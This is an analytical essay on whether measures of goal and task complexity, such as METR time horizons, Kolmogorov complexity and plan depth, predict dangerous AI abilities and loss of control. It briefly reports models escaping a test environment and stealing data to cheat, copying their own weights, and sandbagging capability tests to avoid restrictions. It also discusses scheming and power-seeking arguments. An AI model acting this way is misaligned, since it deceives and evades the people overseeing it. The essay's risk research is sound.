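# Measuring the complexity of goals and tasks, and whether it predicts dangerous AI capability

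## What is being measured, and what counts as dangerous

Researchers have measured the complexity of a goal by the length of its shortest statement, the number of steps that lead to it, and the time skilled people take to reach it. The time measure has become the most influential in AI because METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, uses it to track the progress of AI agents. (An agent is an AI model with tools, such as a command line, that acts over many steps without a person choosing each one.) Reports on AI risk now cite METR's figures when they discuss whether people could lose control of AI systems. This assumes some link between the difficulty of the work a model can finish and the harm it could do, which needs separate evidence.

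### Goals, tasks and ways to measure them

A goal is a criterion for which outcomes count as success. A task is a goal together with a starting situation, the tools allowed and the limits set. The difference matters because a change of tools can make a task trivial without changing the goal. In *MirrorCode*, a test of long programming work that the research group Epoch AI developed with METR, the goal is a new program whose output exactly matches an existing program's. The AI can run the original, read its documentation and see some example tests, but it has no access to the source code or the internet. Each attempt on the leaderboard has a limit of seven days and 10 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). If the AI had the source code, it could achieve the same goal by copying it.

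Description length is the size of the shortest complete statement of a goal in some fixed language. It can be tiny for a goal that nobody knows how to reach. Plan depth is the number of dependent steps that someone must work out or carry out to reach the goal. Independent steps don't add to it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since many people could share them out. Debugging a complex system can't be shared out in this way when each repair exposes a new fault.

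Counting the steps in a task requires deciding what one step is. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) define task complexity as the number and organisation of the distinct skills and steps that a task requires. They follow a 1986 scheme that distinguishes the number of steps, how the steps depend on each other, and changes in the surroundings. They measured only the number of steps, because benchmark descriptions rarely give enough information to estimate the other two. They also merged mouse clicks into purposeful steps, such as adjusting a title's font, because a raw count of actions depends heavily on how a particular agent works.

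Human completion time avoids the problem of units. It is the time a skilled person with little prior context takes to finish a task. METR gets it mostly from baselines, which are timed attempts by people it hires. Wang and colleagues object that this time depends on the person's ability as well as the task's difficulty. They have a point, because METR likens the people it hires to new employees or freelancers, and someone who already knew the code would often be faster.

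In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed using these timings to calculate an AI agent's time horizon. This is the human completion time at which a fitted curve puts the agent's chance of success at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. In a note on common misreadings, METR (2026) stresses that the horizon measures how much serial human labour an agent can replace, not how long it can work alone. Agents usually finish much faster than people do. An agent's horizon also varies with the kind of work. METR's figures come mostly from software tasks, and the same method gave horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use.

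Four examples show how much the measures of goals and tasks differ from one another. One is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player must move a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Another, from *MirrorCode*, is a bioinformatics program called gotree. The times assume that a person types two digits a second and moves one disc a second.

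| Goal | Description length | Plan depth | Human completion time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print a given random 10,000-digit number | Long: about 10,000 digits, or 33,000 bits | Almost none: each digit is independent of the others | An hour or two of typing; seconds with copy and paste |
| Move a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi | Short: a few sentences of rules | Very large: 1,048,575 moves in strict order | About 291 hours by hand; minutes to list the moves with a short program |
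| Prove Fermat's Last Theorem | Short: one line, plus the rules of proof | Large, and unknown until someone finds a proof | About eight years for Andrew Wiles, who built on many others' work |
| Rebuild gotree from its observed behaviour | Very long: everything that a program of about 16,000 lines does | Large: an overall design, then more than 40 commands that rest on it | 2 to 17 weeks, by Epoch AI's estimate |

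The theorem (no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2) has the shortest statement of the four and took the longest to reach. Almost no random number has a description much shorter than itself, yet printing one takes no thought. Someone with a running copy of gotree can state that goal in two words, "match this", because the starting situation already contains the rest of the description.

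The Tower of Hanoi has a huge plan depth but a very short solution. *SmartPlay* (2023), a set of games for testing language models, gives the method in three lines: move all but the largest disc to the spare peg, move the largest disc to its destination, then move the others on top of it. If M(D) is the number of moves for D discs, then M(D) = 2 × M(D − 1) + 1, so M(D) = 2^D − 1. With 20 discs, a person who knows the method has nothing left to work out but still has to make over a million moves. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, call finding the method insight and making the moves execution. Proving the theorem, by contrast, is nearly all insight. The paper notes that experiments often entangle the two.

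Human completion time also obscures that distinction. At 40 hours a week, the disc moves would take a person about seven weeks, which is within the estimate for gotree, although the moves are rote and gotree requires designing a whole program. A task that takes a person weeks can also take AI much less time. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, rebuilt gotree in 14 hours for $251, and the best AI versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests.

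### Loss of control and the abilities behind it

Laws and company policies use the phrase "loss of control" with no agreed meaning. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, lists a California statute, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and several developers' safety policies, and finds no shared understanding of the term that officials could act on.

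The stricter definitions of loss of control depend on whether people can regain it. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a similar test, "no clear path to regaining control", and includes cases where people hand over control passively. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) uses a much broader definition: systems that act with substantial autonomy and pursue objectives their operators cannot reliably predict, constrain or override. By that definition, loss of control has already happened, and the work cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging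 Face. The incident probably does not meet the strict definitions, since people regained control. A usable middle definition is that AI systems act against their operators' wishes and people cannot readily stop or correct them. This includes temporary episodes but excludes ordinary errors that an operator can undo.

Experts disagree on which combination of abilities would be enough to make an AI dangerous, but their lists overlap a good deal, and four abilities recur in some form.

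One dangerous capability is automating AI research. AI companies already use their models for part of their research and development, and Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) treats this practice as a leading route to loss of control. The worry is roughly that AI systems would be building their successors while people are still learning how to check the systems' behaviour.

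Intrusion into computer systems matters because a contained AI system can use it to escape. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how, in July, OpenAI's models exploited an unknown vulnerability to leave their test environment, escalated their privileges, moved across systems and took information that helped them cheat on the test they were taking.

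A system that could acquire money and computing power, and copy itself to new machines, would be hard to switch off. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged this ability patchy. Models could not reliably pass the identity checks that cloud providers require, but in one laboratory study a model copied to new servers what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). By August the Singapore document cited agents that earned cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests of simplified versions of self-replication and AI research, and of the more basic skills that lead up to them.

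Planning against opponents means pursuing a plan while people or monitoring software try to detect and block it. It draws on the ability to deceive, to infer what others believe, and to recognise a test. Most long benchmark tasks require little of this. In one *MirrorCode* run, for example, an AI worked for 19 days without human intervention, but nobody was trying to stop it.

A dangerous capability is one that could contribute to severe harm, and an impressive skill in any of these areas is not enough by itself. CSIS considers a skill dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm, which depends on who uses it and what they already have. In biology, for example, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial of mid-2025 models,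 with 153 participants, found no significant effect on completing the multistage work, so anyone who looked only at the written protocols would have overestimated the danger.

### Capability, propensity and opportunity

Capability is what a model can do, and propensity is what it tends to do. A model may be able to disable its monitoring but almost never try. Opportunity is what the setting allows. A customer service chatbot has no way to copy its weights, however skilled it is, but an agent with access to cloud infrastructure might be able to. *The Loss of Control Playbook* divides opportunity into the deployment context, the resources the system can access, and the actions it is permitted to take.

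The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that loss of control requires sufficient capability, a harmful propensity and an enabling environment. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the EU code also requires providers to assess loss of control as a specified risk, and to examine propensities and affordances as well as capabilities. METR divides its advice on loss of control into three questions: whether agents are aligned with their developer's intentions, whether they could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

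A time horizon measures only capability. Two models with the same horizon can differ widely in how often they try to evade a monitor, and the same model poses different risks at a help desk than in a data centre. In testing, however, a model's propensities, or what it tends to do, can distort measurements of its capability. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would trigger restrictions.

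### What "tracks" could mean

To say that task complexity tracks dangerous ability is to make one of at least three claims, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the measure and the ability rise together from one generation of models to the next. This is easy to satisfy because newer models do better at nearly everything, so almost any two test scores will correlate, much as shoe size and vocabulary correlate among children because both grow with age. Overlap between the tests strengthens the correlation. METR draws its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and AI research and intrusion require the same skills. In advice to the US government, METR also listed long-horizon autonomy itself among the capabilities that amplify risk, and the measure correlates with that ability almost by definition.

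A stricter claim is that a long time horizon is necessary for a dangerous ability, so that no model reaches a worrying level of the ability until its horizon passes some threshold. If that were true, a developer could rule out the ability in any model below the threshold, though a model above it might or might not be dangerous. A single short-horizon model with the ability would refute this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes close to the claim when it says that loss of control would likely require autonomous operation over extended periods. It cites the doubling of time horizons every seven months as a sign that agents are moving in that direction. But it describes time horizons as periods over which agents can operate autonomously, an interpretation METR rejects. So even if loss of control requires long autonomous operation, it may not require a long time horizon.

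The most demanding claim is that the measure forecasts the ability better than general capability does. General capability, G, is the common factor behind a model's scores on many different tests. A researcher could compare models with equal G to see whether those with higher H also show more D, or check whether H forecasts D with less error than G does. If H does no better than G and adds nothing to it, H is redundant as a warning sign, even if it correlates strongly with D. METR (2025) aims to develop better predictors of the capabilities that could lead to loss of control. The practical obstacle is finding enough models with similar G but different H.

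## Theory: how much it takes to state a goal

Description length has the most developed mathematical theory of any of the measures, and writers on AI risk have drawn two claims from it. The first is that the goals people would want a powerful AI to have take very long descriptions, so designers will leave parts out. The second is that harmful goals can have very short descriptions, so training may favour them. Both claims concern what an AI system would try to do. It is fairly clear from the theory that the length of a goal's description does not also indicate what a system can do.

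### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops. A million zeros have a low K because a one-line loop prints them, and so do the first 10,000 digits of π, because a short formula generates them. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n−10 bits, so fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

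K depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. Suppose x has a 500-bit program in language A. To run it in language B, a programmer can put an interpreter for A, written in B, in front of it. If the interpreter is c bits long, then K in B is at most K in A plus c, and c is the same for every x. A 10,000-bit interpreter is small next to a one-megabyte file (8 million bits), but it is 50 times as long as a 200-bit goal, so two sensible languages could rank two short goals in opposite orders. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives the extreme case of a language that encodes one favoured object as "0" and makes everything else very long. What counts as a reasonable language is still an open problem, and a serious one for arguments about AI risk, which often depend on goals as short as "make paperclips".

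No program can compute K for every string. If one could, a second program could go through all strings in order, compute the K of each, and print the first whose K exceeds a million bits. The second program might be only a few thousand bits long, yet it would have printed a string that no program under a million bits can print. Upper bounds are easy to find, because K(x) is at most the length of any program that outputs x. Ruling out shorter programs is harder, because some of them keep running and nobody can tell whether they will ever stop.

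To apply K to a goal, researchers write the goal as a reward function, a rule that gives each state of the world a number, with higher numbers for better states. The goal's complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes this rule. For example, a cleaning robot on a grid of a million squares might get a reward of 1 on its charging pad and 0 everywhere else. Specifying the pad's square takes about 20 bits, and the rest of the program is a little code. A reward function that gives every square an 8-bit number, with no pattern among the numbers, takes about 8 million bits.

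The length also depends on what information the program already has. "Make paperclips" is a short goal only for a system that already has the concept of a paperclip. K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x given y as input. In the gotree task, y is the running program. For a language model, y includes much of human knowledge, so almost any goal with an everyday name is short.

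Since K cannot be computed, people use stand-ins. The easiest is the length of the written goal after compression with a program such as gzip. Adding the size of the decompressor gives an upper bound on K, but the bound can be very loose. For example, gzip finds no pattern in the digits of π, though a short program can generate them. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), an analysis of whether AI systems will fake good behaviour during training, discusses two stand-ins for the complexity of what a neural network has learned. One is the length of the code a programmer would need to rewrite the network's algorithm in a language like Python. The other is roughly the number of parameters (adjustable weights) the network uses to encode it. Carlsmith prefers parameters because they are actually limited during training, but leaves open how to count the ones that encode a particular goal.

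### Short goals that need a lot of computing

K leaves out running time, so a goal that is short to state can be very hard to achieve. For example, a program could search for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by generating every possible string of symbols in order of length, checking each one, and stopping at the first valid proof. The program needs only a proof checker and the statement of the theorem, so the first proof has a low K, even though finding it this way would take many times the age of the universe. The same method works for any achievable goal whose success a program can check. Describing the first solution therefore takes at most a constant number of bits more than describing the goal, however long the solution takes to find.

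The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a repair that adds the logarithm of the running time to the length:

Kt(x) = the minimum, over all programs p that output x, of [length of p + log₂(running time of p)]

Doubling a program's running time adds as much to Kt as making the program one bit longer. If the first proof of the theorem is L bits long, an exhaustive search tries around 2^L strings, which adds about L to the total. Searching therefore gives no lower a total than printing the proof, and Kt stays high unless there is a faster way to reach the proof. Kt is also computable in principle, because a search over programs can stop once every remaining program would have to run too long to do better.

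The physicist Charles Bennett used running time itself as the measure. The logical depth of x is the shortest running time among programs that output x and are within a few bits of the minimum length. A string of zeros is shallow because its short program finishes quickly, and so is a random string, because its shortest program just prints it. A string is deep if all its near-shortest programs take a long time to run. Like K, logical depth is uncomputable.

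| Output | K | Kt | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random 10,000-digit number | About 33,000 bits | Slightly more than K | Low: the program only prints it |
| The full list of moves for a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi | A few hundred bits in an ordinary language | A little over 20 bits more than K | Modest: a few computing steps for each of about a million moves |
| The first formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, L bits long | At most the proof checker plus the statement | At most about L bits | Probably enormous |

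Neither repair gives a practical measure of difficulty. Because Kt counts only the logarithm of running time, making a program run a million times longer adds only about 20 bits, even though the computing costs a million times as much. Both measures also describe how hard it is to produce a solution from nothing, whereas training has already done a lot of the computing for a trained model and stored the results in its weights. The relevant quantity would be something like Kt(solution | model), which differs between models and which nobody can calculate for a large one. Researchers who need a number instead count dependent steps or measure how long people take.

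### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, used K to define the ability of an agent across all possible tasks. For an agent a, the score is

Υ(a) = Σ 2^(−K(m)) × V(a, m)

The sum runs over all computable environments m, and V(a, m) is the agent's expected total reward in m, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each environment includes its own rewards, so it defines a goal as well as a world. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe gets 1/1,024 as much weight. The definition grew out of Hutter's work on AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that learns and acts optimally under this kind of weighting.

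The weighting gives the most importance to performance in simple environments. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection is reasonable, because a preference for simple hypotheses is not obviously a reason to care more about simple tasks. Running a company or breaking into a network takes a very long description, so success at either would barely raise the score. Here too, the choice of language matters, because a language that gives short codes to the environments where an agent does well will raise that agent's score.

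The measure is also hard to use because it is computable only in the limit, as Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They built a prototype test that samples random programs as environments. Such a test estimates a form of general capability. K only determines how much weight each environment gets, and an environment with a small K can still be very hard, for example if it rewards the agent for breaking a cipher that has a simple rule.

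### The complexity of human values

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, has long argued that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity. *Complexity of value*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference work Arbital, makes this argument for an AI whose makers must write down its goal in full and which gets no more data from people once it is finished. The entry claims that any goal short enough to write by hand would lead to a bad outcome.

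The argument is that human values consist of many independent facts, that no short principle generates those facts, and that leaving out a small part of them can destroy most of the value. To support the first claim, Arbital cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake, which includes knowledge, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. It also describes a designer who asks an AI for worthwhile happiness and repeatedly corrects its proposals, each time adding a fact that the earlier corrections didn't contain. The AI first proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards, then a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person living in a simulation.

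The case for independence is fairly good, since attempts to reduce all value to pleasure have gone badly. The case against a short generating principle is weaker. Arbital points out that most 1,000-byte strings don't compress, but human values came from evolution and culture, not a random draw, and that process might have a short description. Arbital concedes that a very small program might in principle pick out human-like values by re-running entire evolutionary histories, but excludes this option because the computing would be unrealistic and the process would create and discard billions of thinking beings. With that exclusion, the claim is about what designers could realistically write and run, which has no formal measure. K ignores running time, and Kt would add only about 150 bits for a run of 10^45 steps.

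A goal's fragility is separate from its length. The gotree goal is very long, yet a version that passes 2,000 of 2,001 tests is probably nearly as useful as a perfect one. Other goals can be ruined by a single omission, as in Arbital's example of a definition of the good life that doesn't require a conscious observer. Arbital also suggests that 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition might secure none of the value, but this is an illustration, and nobody has measured how often omissions have this effect. How often they do probably depends on how strongly the system optimizes, since a system that makes only small changes to the existing world leaves most of the things its goal doesn't mention roughly as they were.

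Language models weaken the argument in one respect. They learn from human text and can describe human values in detail, so K(values | model) may be small even if K(values) is large. Arbital treats learning from people as a way around the problem, though a difficult one, because the training examples may not settle every distinction that matters. A model can also represent a value without acting on it. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* concludes that an AI with a random goal would be very unlikely to maximise human values. That seems right, but training doesn't draw goals at random, so we need to know which goals it favours.

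### Simplicity and the goals that training produces

Carlsmith's report examines scheming, in which a model performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. A model that does well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, such as valuing the coins themselves. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or almost anything else over the long run, because any of these goals would give it a reason to perform well now so that it can gain power later. This wider range of goals makes it easier for training to produce a schemer with a simple one. Training might favour simple goals because they free up parameters that help the model score well, or it might favour simple solutions regardless of score.

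Carlsmith thinks a schemer's goal is probably simpler in some sense, but gives the argument little weight. To do well in training, schemers and non-schemers both need detailed concepts of honesty, human values and reward. The schemer saves only the few bits it takes to point its motivation at one concept instead of another. But it also has to work out why good behaviour serves its plan and keep checking for a chance to defect, which takes extra computation. K reflects the bits saved but not this computation, which Carlsmith guesses outweighs the saving.

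Carlsmith nevertheless estimates about a 25% chance of scheming if developers use standard methods to train a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than humans and aware of its situation. This estimate rests largely on a looser counting argument, which holds that scheming deserves real weight because a great many goals would motivate it. Carlsmith also shows that a strict count would be weak evidence. Even if there were 2^100 scheming goals for every non-scheming goal, and each training step could only halve the options, a hundred extra steps would make up the difference, and a large training run may have more than a million steps.

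Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. They take a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. The number of functions that fit those examples perfectly has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of those functions give wrong answers elsewhere, yet the network learned to add. Bad solutions exist close to the good ones. In another experiment, researchers deliberately produced networks with near-perfect training scores but test accuracy below 53%, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training, with the same possible networks available, reached 98.5%.

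Belrose and Pope reject the argument that schemers are likely because they are simple. If "simple" means having a short description in a language that gives likely outcomes short codes, the argument assumes that schemers are likely. If it means favoured by the actual tendencies of neural network training, the evidence has to come from studying networks, and they think it points away from scheming. They also doubt that a network has a separate goal whose length anyone could measure, and they see a goal as a convenient summary of patterns in behaviour. They put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

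Their parody refutes any count that treats all functions as equally likely. Critics pointed out in the discussion under the essay that it is weaker against a count that weights each function by how many parameter settings produce it. Many more settings produce a simple function than an erratic one, so the weighted count correctly predicts that networks will generalise. The comparison with scheming is also imperfect, because a network that has only memorised its examples fails on new ones, whereas a schemer would answer them correctly.

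One commenter cites a 2023 experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which a program was trained on a video game with a coin always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to go right instead of to collect the coin. Moving the coin in a few per cent of the training games fixed the problem. This fits the idea that training can produce a simple unintended goal, but also shows that a little more data can sometimes rule that goal out. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form of such arguments, which hold only "absent any strong reason" to expect the rarer outcome. Training is meant to supply such a reason, but how well it does so for long-term goals is an empirical question. Kolmogorov complexity can't settle it unless we know the "language" that determines what counts as simple in training.

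### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that developers cannot avoid this dispute by watching a system and choosing the simplest goal that explains what it does. They wrote about inferring human preferences, but the mathematics applies to any agent. They divide an agent into a reward function R, which is what the agent wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all the agent's skills and biases. Together these produce a policy, π = p(R), which gives the agent's action in every situation. The observer knows π perfectly and has to recover R.

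Three absurd explanations always fit the behaviour. The agent may want nothing and follow π regardless. It may be a perfect planner that gets a reward of 1 whenever it does what π prescribes. Or it may be a perfectly bad planner that wants the opposite. Any correct pair of planner p and reward R contains enough information to compute π, so π can't be much more complex than the pair. A few lines of code then turn π into each of the absurd explanations. Their complexity is therefore within a constant of the lowest possible, and a preference for simplicity can't rule them out.

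A true explanation also has an equally simple opposite, because reversing the signs in both the reward function and the planner leaves the behaviour the same. Armstrong and Mindermann obtain similar results with Kt, which also counts running time, though two of the three cases require a planner that can read the reward function's code. They also argue, without proving it, that the true explanation is longer than the absurd ones because it has to specify every bias. For example, it would have to explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

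The result doesn't rule out using other evidence to identify an agent's goal. An observer can exclude many of the absurd explanations by assuming that the agent is roughly rational in some situations, as people often assume about one another. Looking inside the agent can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who might want to win money or might want to flatter her opponent by losing. A single bet could fit either motive, but the steps by which she chose it could reveal her motive if the observer understands what each step represents. For an AI model, a record of good behaviour therefore doesn't show that it has a good goal, even if a good goal is the simplest explanation that occurs to its developers.

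### Orthogonality

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends. A very capable AI could have the sole aim of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and Bostrom thinks such an AI would be easier to build than one with human-like values.

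He allows a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory to hold a complex goal, or be unable to connect such a goal to its decisions. An agent that can rewrite itself might also drop parts of its goal that aren't worth the storage they take up. These are the only direct links between goal length and ability in the argument, and they are weak. A 1,000-byte goal takes 8,000 bits, which is trivial for a model with billions of parameters.

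The thesis is about which agents are possible, and Bostrom notes that it doesn't imply that every combination of goals and abilities is easy to build. Goals and abilities could still be correlated in the systems that companies actually train. For example, users might give more capable models longer and vaguer instructions because they trust them with more. That correlation would come from how people use the models, not from longer instructions making them more capable.

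Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. An agent can usually do more for its goal if it continues to exist and nobody changes the goal. If this is right, a short goal and a long one could lead to the same dangerous behaviour.

### The power-seeking theorems

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this idea using Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves between states and each action leads to new states with fixed probabilities. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

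They define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the best total reward available from state s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in s, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite when γ is close to 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. If the agent can choose to stay or move permanently to one other state, the power is 2/3, because the better of two random rewards averages 2/3.

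The central argument rests on swapping rewards between states. Imagine an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward and must end up in one of three permanent states: switched off, in room A, or in room B. There are six ways to assign three different rewards to these states, and being switched off is best in only two of them. With 99 rooms, it would be best in one assignment out of 100. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that, for any reward function, at least half of its rearrangements favour the larger set of options, provided that this set contains a copy of the smaller one. In the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid immediate death, even though most of them are nothing like the game's own scoring.

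The theorem doesn't account for complexity, since it counts every rearrangement once, however long its description. The majority favouring survival can disappear if each goal is instead weighted by 2^(−K). Suppose a short goal favours shutdown and it takes 20 bits to describe a swap that makes it favour survival. The new goal's description is at most about 20 bits longer, so the new goal has at least around a millionth of the original's weight. The weight this guarantees for goals that favour survival is far below a majority. The theorem also depends on attaching rewards to states. If rewards can depend on the agent's whole history of actions, a reward function can favour any sequence of actions as easily as any other, and most objectives no longer favour keeping options open.

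The proofs assume that the agent behaves optimally in a finite environment it can observe completely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that many real tasks are only partly observable and that trained systems are rarely optimal. They also point out that designers don't pick reward functions at random, and that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. Even within the theory, seeking power is not always optimal. In one example, an action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 instead of 2/3 but is optimal for only a third of random reward functions.

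Power in this sense also differs from power over people. An agent can keep its options open without reducing anyone else's, and Turner and colleagues don't settle when it would reduce them. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges the use of such theorems as evidence that AI may soon threaten humanity's existence. The criticism is fair as far as the mathematics goes. The theorems identify an incentive that many goals share in certain environments, but they don't establish whether a trained system will recognise that incentive and act on it.

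An agent's ability also matters. In another example from the paper, a state leads to two valuable outcomes, but each requires one particular action out of 10^(10^10). An optimal agent would count both outcomes among its options, but a real agent would almost certainly never find them. Similarly, an incentive to resist shutdown has little effect if the system can't carry out a plan to resist.

### Misspecified goals and capable systems

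Description length is relevant to misspecified goals, meaning goals that omit or distort part of what their designers intended. The length of a goal, given the information already in the model, is the minimum information that trainers have to supply. A yes-or-no judgement on a model's behaviour carries at most one bit, so if 1,000 bytes of the intended goal are still undetermined, trainers need at least 8,000 judgements. In practice they need many more, because most judgements repeat what earlier ones implied. If 50 bytes are still undetermined when training ends, 2^400 different completions are possible. Trainers therefore have reason to worry about a long goal that their data barely covers. How much harm a wrong completion would do depends on its content and on the power of the system pursuing it.

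A goal's description length indicates almost nothing about a system's power to achieve it. Winning a game of chess takes the same number of bits to state as a goal for a beginner as for the best chess program. A ban on long goals wouldn't keep a capable system safe, because a goal as short as counting sand could still give it a reason to avoid being switched off. Whether it could avoid this depends on how much work it would take to get past the people and safeguards in its way, which can't be estimated from the length of its goal.

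## Puzzle experiments: how many steps a goal needs

The number of steps a goal needs, or its plan depth, seems a better guide to difficulty than the length of its description. Puzzles are convenient for studying plan depth because a researcher can lengthen the solution by adding a disc or a checker, without changing the rules. In several experiments, language models failed abruptly once solutions passed a certain length, and some researchers took this as a limit on the models' ability to reason. Later work suggests that much of the failure comes from small errors in carrying out long procedures, and that a model can rarely undo these errors in a puzzle.

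### What planning depth can mean

Researchers use "planning depth" for at least four quantities. It can mean the length of the shortest plan, or the amount of search, which is how many possibilities a solver has to consider before finding a plan. It can also mean how many future steps a system takes into account before it acts, or how many steps it can carry out without a mistake. (Logical depth is different again, since it measures a program's running time.)

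A problem with a long solution can require less search than one with a short solution. Moving eight discs in the Tower of Hanoi takes 255 moves, but anyone who knows the method can make them without searching. A hard chess puzzle may take three moves but require a player to consider thousands of positions.

An agent can also take more steps than its task requires. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into eighty, so a long run may mean the agent is struggling. Its main example is a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes, in which only two actions changed anything outside the agent. One renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person.

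### Why some long plans are easy to find

Planning is very hard in the worst case because possibilities multiply. A world described by 50 yes-or-no facts has about a quadrillion possible states, and the shortest plan may pass through a large share of them. In 1994 Tom Bylander proved that, in a standard language for planning problems, deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computer takes.

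Most practical problems are much easier than this. Planning width, a measure Nir Lipovetzky and Hector Geffner proposed in 2012, helps explain why. Width is roughly the number of facts a solver has to track together to find a shortest plan. A robot that has to deliver one of 50 parcels in a warehouse with 10,000 squares could need hundreds of moves, and the parcels can be arranged in astronomically many ways. But the solver only needs to track the robot's position and whether it is holding the right parcel, which gives 20,000 combinations.

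Lipovetzky and Geffner's search method discards any state that doesn't contain a new combination of at most k facts. The work grows roughly as the number of facts to the power k, so the search is fast when k is one or two. They found that a k of one or two was enough to solve most standard test problems whose goal was a single fact.

The Tower of Hanoi is easy for people and programs because they know a short recursive method, which neither width nor plan length measures. In a problem of width k, each step of the shortest plan reaches a new combination of at most k facts, so the plan can't be longer than the number of such combinations. The number of facts needed to describe the puzzle grows only with the square of the number of discs, but the solution doubles in length with each disc, so the width has to keep growing. A large version would be hard for a general planner.

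### Look-ahead inside a chess network

It is hard to tell from behaviour alone how far ahead a system plans, because a good move could come from calculation or from recognising a familiar pattern. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) therefore examined the internal workings of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They used only its neural network, which picks a move from a single position, without the separate search that the full program runs.

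Jenner and colleagues collected 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. For each puzzle, they altered the position slightly and copied parts of the network's internal state for the altered position into its state for the original. One part corresponded to the square the player would move to after the opponent's reply. Changing that part reduced the odds of the correct first move by as much, on average, as a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. They also trained a simple probe to predict that later move from the network's internal state, and it was right 92% of the time.

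This is good evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it, at least in difficult positions chosen to show this. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that the same network looks up to seven moves ahead, but the amount of look-ahead varied greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) found that other tendencies learned in training can override the look-ahead. A single figure for how far ahead the network looks would therefore be misleading.

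Language models also do worse when they have to plan further ahead. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), every model was less accurate when it had to predict its next three steps instead of one, even though it could see the results of earlier actions. Part of the drop may occur simply because there are more steps to get right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time gets three in a row right about half the time.

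### The dispute over reasoning collapse

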